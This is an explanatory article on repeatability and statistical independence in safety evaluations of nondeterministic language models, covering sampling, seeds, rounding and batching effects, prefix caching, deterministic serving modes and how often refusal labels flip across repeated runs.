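# Repeatability assumptions when evaluating nondeterministic AI models

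## What do repeatability and independence mean when testing a model?

A language model produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Companies and government institutes test these models for unsafe behaviour by sending a prompt, such as a request for help with making a weapon, and recording whether the answer is acceptable. The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, so a single result is a sample from a distribution of possible behaviour, like one toss of a coin.

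To save time and money, evaluators store answers and reuse them when the same prompt comes up again, merge duplicate answers, and compute several statistics from one batch of outputs. Some of these shortcuts assume that a new call would have given the same output, while others assume that the reused outputs count as separate pieces of evidence. These two assumptions are easy to confuse, and they conflict when a model's outputs vary.

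### From a request to one output

A request consists of everything that goes to the model in one call: the prompt, any earlier messages, definitions of the tools the model may use, and the sampling settings. The model handles text as tokens, chunks that in English average about four characters by the estimate in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

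p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. The temperature controls how widely the model samples among next tokens. The software draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, then the model computes new scores for the next position. Producing one answer may take hundreds of draws, and a different token early on changes the distribution for every later token.

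Suppose only two opening tokens are plausible after a dangerous prompt. One leads to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal token's score is higher by 3. At temperature T = 1, the probability of compliance is 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. At T = 0.5, it is 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. As T approaches zero, so does the probability of compliance, and in the limit the software always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and users usually request it by setting the temperature to zero.

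In this example, greedy decoding removes the failure from the test rather than measuring its 4.7% rate more precisely. Roughly one user in twenty at the ordinary setting would still encounter it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the general point that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, whereas averaging over many samples or fixing the seed does not.

The seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is the same every time for the same seed. To pick a token, the software can divide the range from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and take the token whose segment contains the generator's next number. The same seed therefore gives the same text if the probabilities are also the same, but these may vary for reasons that include rounding in the server's arithmetic. In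 *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI therefore promises a best effort but no guarantee. Microsoft's *reproducible output* carries a similar warning and adds that longer responses generally vary more.

Evaluators of recent commercial models often have no such controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting any temperature other than the default causes an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and can cause one on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Users of OpenAI's developer forum have posted the same kind of error in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, one user complains that the company is withdrawing the seed as well. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's plans, but the error message is clear. Evaluators cannot turn off the variation in models like these, so they have to measure it.

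### Repeatability, reproducibility and independence

The official definitions of repeatability and reproducibility come from metrology, the science of measurement. The international vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under "repeatability conditions", meaning the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. Between the two is intermediate precision, which applies to measurements that keep the same procedure and location but extend over a longer period, in which the equipment may change. Testing a commercial model in March and again in June probably falls under intermediate precision, because the provider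 may have altered its servers in between.

*Repeatability condition of measurement* (2025), from chemistry's standards body IUPAC, retains a note that a condition is a repeatability condition only relative to a stated set of conditions. So the claim "the model is repeatable" is incomplete until the evaluator lists what stayed the same, including the model version, settings and seed. Metrologists also treat repeatability as a matter of degree and usually express it as a standard deviation. Replacing a model call with a stored answer requires the limiting case of zero spread, in which repeating a request under the same conditions gives the same output.

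AI researchers use these words loosely. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, in which "reproducibility" means that a different team gets the same result with the same measuring system. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "repeatability" for agreement between answers to an identical prompt, and "reproducibility" for agreement across rewordings of a question. By those definitions, GPT-5 scored higher for reproducibility (0.962 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for repeatability (0.932). This would be odd in metrology, where more things can vary under reproducibility conditions than under repeatability conditions. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both held the same things constant.

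In probability theory, two outputs are independent samples if they come from the same distribution and knowing one gives no further information about the other. For outputs Y₁ and Y₂ to the same request, the second condition is that P(Y₂ = y | Y₁) = P(Y₂ = y) for every possible text y. Language models meet this condition unusually well. As Wang observes, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts before answering again. A new call to a model starts from the request alone, so an earlier answer has no influence unless the evaluator leaves it in the message history.

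If a stored output is returned a second time, the two outputs match, so the repeatability requirement is met. But Y₂ is just Y₁ again, so the evaluator still has only one draw. Two fresh calls give two draws, though the texts may differ.

*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) turns this distinction into a programming tool, in which the programmer marks each use of a model as either Repeatable or Independent. In the paper's example, a program asks a model for a number between 1 and 1000. Under the Repeatable marking, the program receives 131, and when it later asks for two numbers, it receives 131 again, followed by 561. Under the Independent marking, a request for two numbers returns 131 and 561, and the next request for two returns 452 and 980. The first pair came from storage, but the numbers are still independent because the model produced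 them as separate draws and the program had not yet used them under that marking. Storing draws therefore preserves independence as long as no draw is counted twice.

Using a different seed for each call can make an experiment's draws both independent and repeatable. An evaluator can treat ten calls with ten different seeds as independent draws, and a colleague with the list of seeds can regenerate each one. If all ten calls use the seed 42, they produce ten copies of one draw, to the extent that the seed works.

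The conflict between repeatability and independence disappears in one case, when a model gives the same output to a request every time. The output distribution then has all its weight on one text, so a second call would add no information and reusing the first output loses nothing. (Mathematically, a constant is independent of everything.) Whether a given model and request come close to this case has to be tested, even at a temperature of zero.

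An evaluator also cannot tell whether an answer was reused just by comparing texts. Dai and colleagues note in a footnote that independence does not imply uniqueness. The probability that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs. For a number spread evenly over 1 to 1000, this is one in a thousand, so a match would be suspicious. But if a model answers a dangerous prompt with the same one-sentence refusal 90% of the time, two independent answers will match with probability at least 81%. That refusal will appear twice in a row with probability 90% if a cache replays the first answer and 81% if both answers are fresh, so seeing it twice raises the odds that a cache was used by a factor of only about 1.1. A long answer that recurs word for word at a temperature of 1 is much stronger evidence of caching, but a log of which calls reached the model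 is better evidence than any matching text.

### When the rate repeats and the outputs do not

Safety evaluators mostly report rates, and a rate can be stable even when the outputs behind it are not. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, one pass through the set will usually give between 80 and 120 failures, so the measured rate repeats fairly well. But of the 100 or so prompts that failed in the first pass, only about ten will fail in the second. If instead 100 of the prompts always fail and the other 900 never do, the rate is still 10%, but the same 100 prompts fail every time. A list of failures based on one answer per prompt therefore identifies the dangerous prompts in the second case, but is a largely accidental selection in the first.

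Published measurements of repeatability vary considerably. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) ran ten model configurations through a 48-item test five times per condition and found that the average scores were steady, with a standard error from repetition of at most 1.5 percentage points. If this is the usual standard error of a mean of five, though, single passes could still have had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The figure also doesn't show whether the models answered the same items correctly each time. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes less stable results on a benchmark where the measured difference between two set-ups had a median spread of 14.4 points across identical re-runs.

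Part of the variation can come from the scoring. Many tests use a judge, a model that labels or scores another model's output, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders. One judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. Judging a stored answer again can therefore produce a new label, while reusing the stored label hides that possibility, and "we reused the results" could describe either practice.

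Agents, models that carry out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, complicate the idea of "the same request" because each tool result becomes part of the next request. The unit of testing is the run, one complete execution of a test item from the first request to the scored result. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results; the UK's AI Security Institute calls its record of much the same material a transcript. If two runs differ at the third step, the model is answering different requests from the fourth step on, so an evaluator who wants another independent sample of the agent's behaviour needs another whole run.

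### Four quantities a safety test may seek

Whether reuse is valid depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The simplest quantity is the failure probability p(x), the chance that prompt x produces the unwanted behaviour in one run. A developer would want to know this for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that people have begun to share online. If 100 independent runs produce seven failures, the estimate is 7%. If the developer makes one run and replays it 99 times, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, and the apparent sample size of 100 makes it seem more reliable than it is.

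Evaluators often want to estimate an average over prompts, and they need to decide which prompts it covers. The average over a fixed set of N prompts is (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ). The average over a wider population is the expected value of p(X), where X is a prompt drawn at random from, say, all the requests for weapons advice that users might write. For correct answers, *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls these averages benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST finds that the error bars most evaluators would compute, from the spread of scores across questions, are valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed set. So two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

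For either average, one fresh output per prompt gives an estimate that is right on average, even though it reveals very little about any single prompt. It is legitimate to store those outputs and score them again with a better judge, but not to present a replay of them as a second pass, because the two passes will agree exactly and the model will seem free of variation. More runs of the same prompts reduce the uncertainty, but only part of it for the population average, because the prompts were also chosen by chance. An evaluator who wants the population average and has a limited budget may do better to add new prompts than to run the same ones again.

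Wang thinks that most evaluations are meant to measure performance on the population that the questions are drawn from, and that a fixed set is the right target only where those particular questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Safety testing probably has more such cases than this suggests. For example, a model's performance on attacks already in circulation is worth measuring whether or not those attacks represent a wider population.

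The remaining quantity is the chance of at least one failure in k attempts, which matters when an attacker can try again. For one prompt and independent runs, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of failure on each run. A 5% failure probability becomes 64% over 20 attempts. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a 75% success rate per run has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three runs. If "success" means behaving safely, the chance of at least one failure in those runs is about 58%.

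A cache that returns one stored answer per prompt makes this measurement invalid. All 20 attempts return the same answer, so they amount to one attempt, and the expected result stays at 5% however large k becomes. The same stored answers, each counted once, can still be used to estimate the average over a fixed set of prompts.

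## Why can the same request produce different outputs?

Answers vary at ordinary temperatures mainly because of random sampling. A fixed seed removes this variation only if the token probabilities also stay the same, and even a small shift in them can change a long answer.

Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 95.26%, as in the earlier example at temperature 1, so the model outputs it when the random number is below 0.9526. If rounding on the server moves that boundary to 0.9525, the same seed gives a different token only when the random number falls between the two values, or once in 10,000 draws. If a shift of that size occurs at each of 1,000 positions in an answer, the chance that at least one token changes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

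The seed also has to be set separately for each request. A server usually processes many requests together, and if they share one random generator, the numbers a request receives can depend on its place in the group. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own generator state. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another solution in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server. SGLang uses the seed to compute a random number for each possible token, adds it to the token's score (after dividing the score by the temperature) and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability that the usual formula gives it. The same scores and seed then always lead to the same token, even at a temperature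 above zero.

### Rounding and server load

The same request often produces different outputs even with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, and on some tasks the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by as much as 15%. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, was deterministic when they ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations. They suspected that these optimizations caused the variation, but could not inspect the hosted services to confirm it.

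The underlying cause is rounding. Computers handle most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding three 4s to 1000 one after another therefore leaves 1000. Adding them in pairs, as (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4), gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the effect remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.

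According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work normally doesn't affect the calculation of a language model's next token. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives results that are identical to the last bit. The lab therefore rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order of additions changes because the GPU's many cores finish their shares in an unpredictable sequence.

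The order changes because the server's workload changes. Servers group requests into batches. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a GPU adding up a row of four numbers, a to d. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) splits it between two processors to keep both busy, and the sum is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor can take whole rows, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. These are the two orders that gave 1010 and 1000 above. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the last digits of the scores for an evaluator's prompt.

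### From a rounding error to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a change in the last digits of the token scores usually has no effect, because the same token still scores highest. When two tokens are almost tied, however, the change can alter which one is chosen. That choice affects every later token, so the two answers may soon have little in common.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New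 York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 items evenly among four free cores, giving each 250, but would split them differently if the number of free cores changed. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The prompt, model and temperature stayed the same, so this is good evidence that batch effects caused the variation in that set-up.

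Batch invariance slowed generation in a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU. The open-source serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than normal.

### A deterministic calculation in an unpredictable service

The service is nondeterministic even though every kernel is deterministic. The output of a greedy call can be written as y = f(x, b), where x is the request and b describes the batch in which the server processes it. Because f is deterministic, everyone would get the same answers again if the server received exactly the same set of requests at the same times. But a user supplies only x. The batch b depends on other people's traffic, which the user can neither see nor control, so the variation in y appears random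 to the user. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same would happen on other kinds of processor.

Evaluators who repeat greedy calls to a busy service are therefore not sampling from the distribution that people encounter at the ordinary temperature. The eight "New York City" answers reflect a near-tie in the model combined with whatever batch sizes occurred during the test, and different traffic could have produced two such answers or 200. The calls also may not be independent. Two requests that arrive in the same second probably encounter a similar load, so ten greedy calls in a quick burst could agree more often than ten spread over a week.

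### Hidden state in the prefix cache

Outputs can differ even when a server has only one user. Most serving programs keep a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt. If a later request begins with the same text, the server reuses these results and generates a new output from there. Agents benefit most because they resend their whole growing history at each step. Reuse can affect the output as well as the speed, because the server may have computed the stored results one token at a time while generating an earlier answer, whereas without the cache it would process the same text in large blocks. The two methods can add numbers in a different order, as can happen with different batch sizes.

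*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect with a paired design. The researchers ran the same workload twice with prefix reuse on and twice with it off. They used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and sent requests one at a time so that the batch could not vary. The workload consisted of 80 agent episodes of about ten requests each. Each episode was a complete run of a multi-step task with simulated tools. They tested ten combinations of model, number format and serving program.

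With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten combinations, down to the reported probability of each of 277,280 tokens. This rules out most other explanations for the differences seen with reuse on. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, ran on the serving program llama.cpp, trajectories with and without reuse differed in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits each, as is common on modest hardware. Both figures are averages over ten random orderings of the episodes. On vLLM, the same model's trajectories differed in 62.5% of episodes with 16-bit weights, but the researchers did not test compressed weights there.

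The evidence suggests that compression increases divergence more by making the disturbance larger than by producing more near-ties. Between 16-bit and three-bit weights, the share of near-ties grew about 1.2 times, while the change that the cache made to the gap between the top two scores grew 4.9 times. Converting the four-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers, which kept almost the same values but sent them through the 16-bit kernels, reduced divergence to 33.4% of episodes. Most of the increase therefore comes from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights, and other serving programs may behave differently.

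Rounding is also more likely to change an answer when the gap between the top two scores is small. At four bits, the token changed at two of the three positions where the gap was less than 0.01, at 20 of the 246 where it was between 0.3 and 1, and at none of the 8,038 where it was above 3. In the earlier example, the refusal token led by 3, so even a hundred greedy repeats would probably show no failures, although the failure rate at temperature 1 is 4.7%.

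Small chances of a changed answer also add up over an episode. On single mathematics questions at 16 bits, prefix reuse changed only 3.5% of answers. If each of ten requests in an episode had that chance of changing, about 30% of episodes would diverge, not far from the 37.4% observed in the agent test. At four bits, 45.4% of single answers changed, so the same calculation gives more than 99%, but only 82.5% of episodes diverged. The two workloads differ, so the rate for single questions is only a rough guide to how often agent episodes diverge.

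Runs with reuse on differed from each other as well as from runs with reuse off. When the researchers repeated the four-bit workload on llama.cpp's default settings, 31 of 80 episodes changed. The program also stores whole past conversations, and switching off that store reduced the number to one. The remaining episode was the first in the sequence, so it started with an empty cache on the first pass and with leftover data from that pass on the second.

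In the most informative control, the researchers put the cache into a known state before serving each of 100 mathematics questions. Cached answers always matched each other, as did recomputed answers. At four bits, however, the cached and recomputed answers differed on 43 questions. *Same Request, Different Answer* concludes that the server is deterministic once its cache state is known. In the notation above, the output is y = f(x, b, c), where c is the state of the cache. The request does not include c, the server does not reset it between runs by default, and the response reports at most the number of reused tokens. A tester who sees a harmful answer and resends the same request may fail to reproduce it simply because the cache state has changed.

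Resetting the state can be awkward. The llama.cpp command for erasing the cache reported success but left the stored state in place. The researchers instead used a per-request setting that forces the server to recompute the prompt. Restarting the server also works, and took 2.2 seconds in their set-up. Turning off only the store of past conversations increased the average time per request by 5%, whereas recomputing every prompt tripled it.

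Caching did not measurably reduce accuracy in mathematics. In 1,300 comparisons on 500 problems, the cached and recomputed answers differed in correctness 20 times. The cached answer was right in 13 of those cases and the recomputed one in seven, a net difference of 0.46 percentage points in favor of caching (95% interval −0.15 to +1.15). The models rarely solved the agent tasks, so those results could not show whether caching affected performance. The tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU, so the percentages may not carry over to large hosted models. Average accuracy in mathematics also doesn't show how often a safety label changes, which has to be measured separately.

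### What deterministic modes offer and what they cost

Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can now switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang. vLLM's mode, described in *Batch Invariance*, is still in beta and works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. Both modes support seeded sampling above temperature 0. SGLang's can also keep the prefix cache on, but only with some of its attention kernels.

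Deterministic modes work in many cases. LMSYS ran a set of prompts 50 times under different batching conditions and found up to 18 distinct outputs in SGLang's normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test, which required all the scores for the next token to match bit for bit. They varied the batch, the size of the blocks in which the server read the prompt, and the use of the prefix cache. They also compared scores computed while generating a text with scores computed while reading the same text as a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations they tried passed all 784 comparisons, as did one of SGLang's. The other SGLang configuration matched in only three of 384 comparisons between generating and reading.

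For another small model, Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every category. vLLM lists Gemma 2 among its tested models but not Gemma 3, so these failures don't necessarily contradict its claims. A mismatch in the scores also doesn't necessarily change any token. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that the mode works for a model just because the server accepts the setting. Qin and colleagues built their own system, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof of determinism that rests on stated assumptions about the kernels and compiler. It passed every comparison on seven models, but currently runs on only one GPU.

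Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary with the model and the baseline. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for an eight-billion-parameter model with its two better-performing kernels, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On much larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism also slows other users' requests, because it forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels. In one example, this cut throughput by 56%. Such slowdowns may help explain why commercial services rarely offer deterministic mode.

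Newer methods make outputs repeatable with less loss of speed. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary fast kernels and control the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches padded to a fixed size with dummy entries, so it adds numbers in the same order whether the server is busy or quiet. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels, and its outputs were identical throughout their tests.

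All these guarantees apply only to one fixed set-up. A different GPU, software version, number format or way of dividing the model among several GPUs can change the arithmetic, so repeating the test on another set-up may produce different text even with the deterministic mode on. Determinism also does not imply correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition of determinism.

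### Settings on hosted models

Evaluators of the leading hosted models have much less control. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that value, so evaluators cannot set their temperature. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, but the evaluator is then testing the model without its reasoning, and the results may not apply to the version most people use. The same restriction applies to token probabilities, so an evaluator cannot see whether a model that refused was almost as likely to comply.

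Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and related sampling settings, some values of which cause an error. These models also adjust how long they reason, and an evaluator cannot turn the reasoning off. Longer outputs leave more room for divergence. Atil and colleagues found that agreement between repeated runs declined as outputs grew longer, although they tested much older models.

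The models that still accept a seed are mainly older ones. Microsoft demonstrates the seed on GPT-4o, with a temperature of 0.7. In a 2025 forum thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a user reports that GPT-4.1 still accepts one, but only through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. Even when accepted, a seed does not control the batch or the cache. For a test that must produce identical output each time, the practical choice is an open-weight model on a server that the evaluator controls.

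### Which claims need identical outputs?

A claim needs bit-identical outputs if it depends on what one particular call would have returned, such as the claim that a given request to a given model produces a given text. A saved log can prove that a model once wrote instructions for a weapon, which is enough for many purposes. Claiming that the developer can regenerate the same instructions from the request is stronger, and requires a repeatable set-up and a record of everything that affects the output, including the serving program and its version, number format, hardware, seed and cache settings.

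An evaluator can attribute a change to a cause from a single pair of outputs only if identical requests always give identical outputs. Suppose an evaluator adds a sentence to a model's instructions and the answer under greedy decoding changes from compliance to refusal. If the original request always gives the same output, the new sentence caused the change. Otherwise, the server's load may have caused it, and the evaluator needs to compare refusal rates over many runs with and without the sentence. Automated checks that compare a new answer with an old one character by character also require identical requests to give identical outputs.

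An evaluator can estimate rates from outputs that all differ, provided that the output distribution stays the same throughout the test and the draws are independent. These rates include the failure probability of a prompt, the average over a set of prompts and the chance of at least one failure in several attempts. A deterministic mode can undermine these estimates if the evaluator overlooks the seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 by default, so repeated calls return copies of one draw unless the evaluator supplies a different seed each time.

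The assumption that a model's output distribution is stable can also fail. *Same Request, Different Answer* warns that testing two models or two prompts at different times on a shared service confounds the comparison with changes in the service's other traffic. Alternating calls between the two models exposes both to similar conditions, which removes most of this problem without requiring any output to repeat.

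## How often does a safety verdict change when a test is repeated?

Two answers can differ in wording and still both be refusals, so an evaluator also needs to know how often the safety label changes. Larsen (2026) measured this in *The Instability of Safety* by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were direct, undisguised requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

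The flip rate over all 20 runs was between 18.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model, and averaged 24.9%. These figures mix four temperatures, so some of the flips may reflect the change of setting. The flip rates over five runs at a single temperature are closer to a test of repeatability:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
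| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% with greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate of full compliance, however, was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), which Larsen suggests may be because the answers became less coherent. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 (92.5% of responses), also had the highest flip rate over 20 runs. Gemma had the lowest flip rate, although it refused least often (78.5%).

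Many safety tests use only two labels, safe and unsafe. The average flip rate over 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe. So for more than half of the prompts that flipped, the label changed only between refusal and partial compliance.

The flip rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. By that definition, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. These figures are rough. Unless some prompts belong to two categories, three of the twelve categories would together contain about 132 unstable prompts, more than the paper reports in total for any model. If the pattern is right, though, a test set without copyright requests would have a noticeably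 lower flip rate.

### How much of the change comes from the judge?

Larsen looked for byte-for-byte identical responses from two of the models to separate changes in the text from changes in the judge's verdict. With greedy decoding, Llama gave the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts (643 of 876), and Qwen 2.5 did so on 17.6% (154). When the text was identical, any change in verdict must have come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. The judge gave mixed labels on one of the 643 Llama prompts and nine of the 154 Qwen prompts.

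The label flipped on about 44 of the 233 prompts where Llama's text varied, or 19%, against 0.2% where the text was identical. Almost all of Llama's flips under greedy decoding occurred where the text had changed. For Qwen 2.5, the label flipped on 72 of the 722 prompts where the text varied, or 10%, against 5.8% where it was identical. Larsen attributes at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips to the judge, but the true number may be much higher. If the 5.8% rate applied to every prompt, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips. This is a rough estimate, because prompts that always receive the same answer may be easier or harder to judge.

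Across all temperatures, the judge disagreed with itself on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. An evaluator who measures a judge's noise on one model therefore can't assume the same rate for another. Larsen could not run this check on Qwen 3 or Gemma, so the cause of Qwen 3's 12% flip rate under greedy decoding remains unclear. Giving identical responses a single shared label would stop these flips but would not make the label more likely to be correct.

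Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, mainly because most were clear refusals. But of the 2,915 responses that Claude labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417, or 49%. For the same responses, the 20-run flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude.

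When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop does not measure judge noise. The filter removes some borderline answers the models really did produce and keeps any errors the judges share.

Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of a judge's instructions on responses from six models. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. An evaluator who used only one version would not see this variation, however many times they repeated the test.

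### Flip rate depends on the number of runs

Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of runs. Suppose a prompt receives one label with probability 1 − q and another with probability q. The chance of seeing both labels in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

If q is 5%, the chance that the runs produce different labels is 9.5% for two runs, 23% for five, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. With enough runs, every prompt whose label can change will show a change, and the flip rate no longer distinguishes a prompt that fails half the time from one that fails once in 50 attempts. This effect explains part of the difference between the five-run and 20-run columns in the table above.

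Occasional judge errors also add up over repeated runs. If a judge mislabeled 2% of responses at random, a model that always refused would appear to flip on 33% of prompts in a 20-run test. Real errors probably cluster on borderline responses, which would lower the figure.

The share of pairs of runs that disagree is a better measure for comparing studies. For the prompt above, its expected value is 2q(1 − q), or 9.5%, regardless of the number of runs, though more runs make the estimate more precise. Larsen's figures for the judge's disagreement with itself are also shares of disagreeing pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with the flip rates.

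### Agreement with the majority label

Larsen also measured how often a single response has the same label as the majority of responses to its prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama judge, one response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding, 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. At temperature 1.0, the majority of three matched the majority of five 94.8% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends one run per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

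This recommendation makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know the majority label. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, the majority label will be "refusal" for nearly all of them, and a single response will match it about 90% of the time. By Larsen's measure, the 100 or so harmful answers in a single pass are misclassifications. Yet the single pass gives a correct estimate of the failure rate, about 10%, whereas a majority vote over 20 runs would put it at almost zero. Adding more runs per prompt makes the majority label more consistent, but it also makes the estimated failure rate less accurate.

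Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model in Larsen's data, 454 produced full compliance at least once. In about half of these, the model complied in no more than half of its responses. Larsen's estimates imply that in about 31% of the 454, the model complied less than a fifth of the time, so the majority label would nearly always hide the failure. To estimate risk, an evaluator should record the fraction of harmful answers for each prompt and average those fractions.

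The reference label, which Larsen calls "ground truth", is also less reliable than that term implies. It is the majority label of the same five responses from which the single response is drawn, so each response is compared with a majority it helped determine. If refusal and compliance are equally likely for a prompt, a response picked from the five will match their majority label 69% of the time on average, although a fresh response would match it only 50% of the time. When all five responses are used, agreement is 100% by construction. The true agreement with a model's most probable label is therefore probably somewhat lower than Larsen's figures for borderline prompts.

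### What a single pass can measure

Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This risk is much greater for individual prompts than for the overall refusal rate. For Llama at temperature 1, with Claude as the judge, responses departed from their prompt's majority label 7.4% of the time on average, so two runs would disagree on at most about 15% of prompts on average. Many of these disagreements cancel out in the overall refusal rate. If responses to different prompts vary independently, the refusal rate over 876 prompts has a standard deviation of at most 0.9 percentage points between runs.

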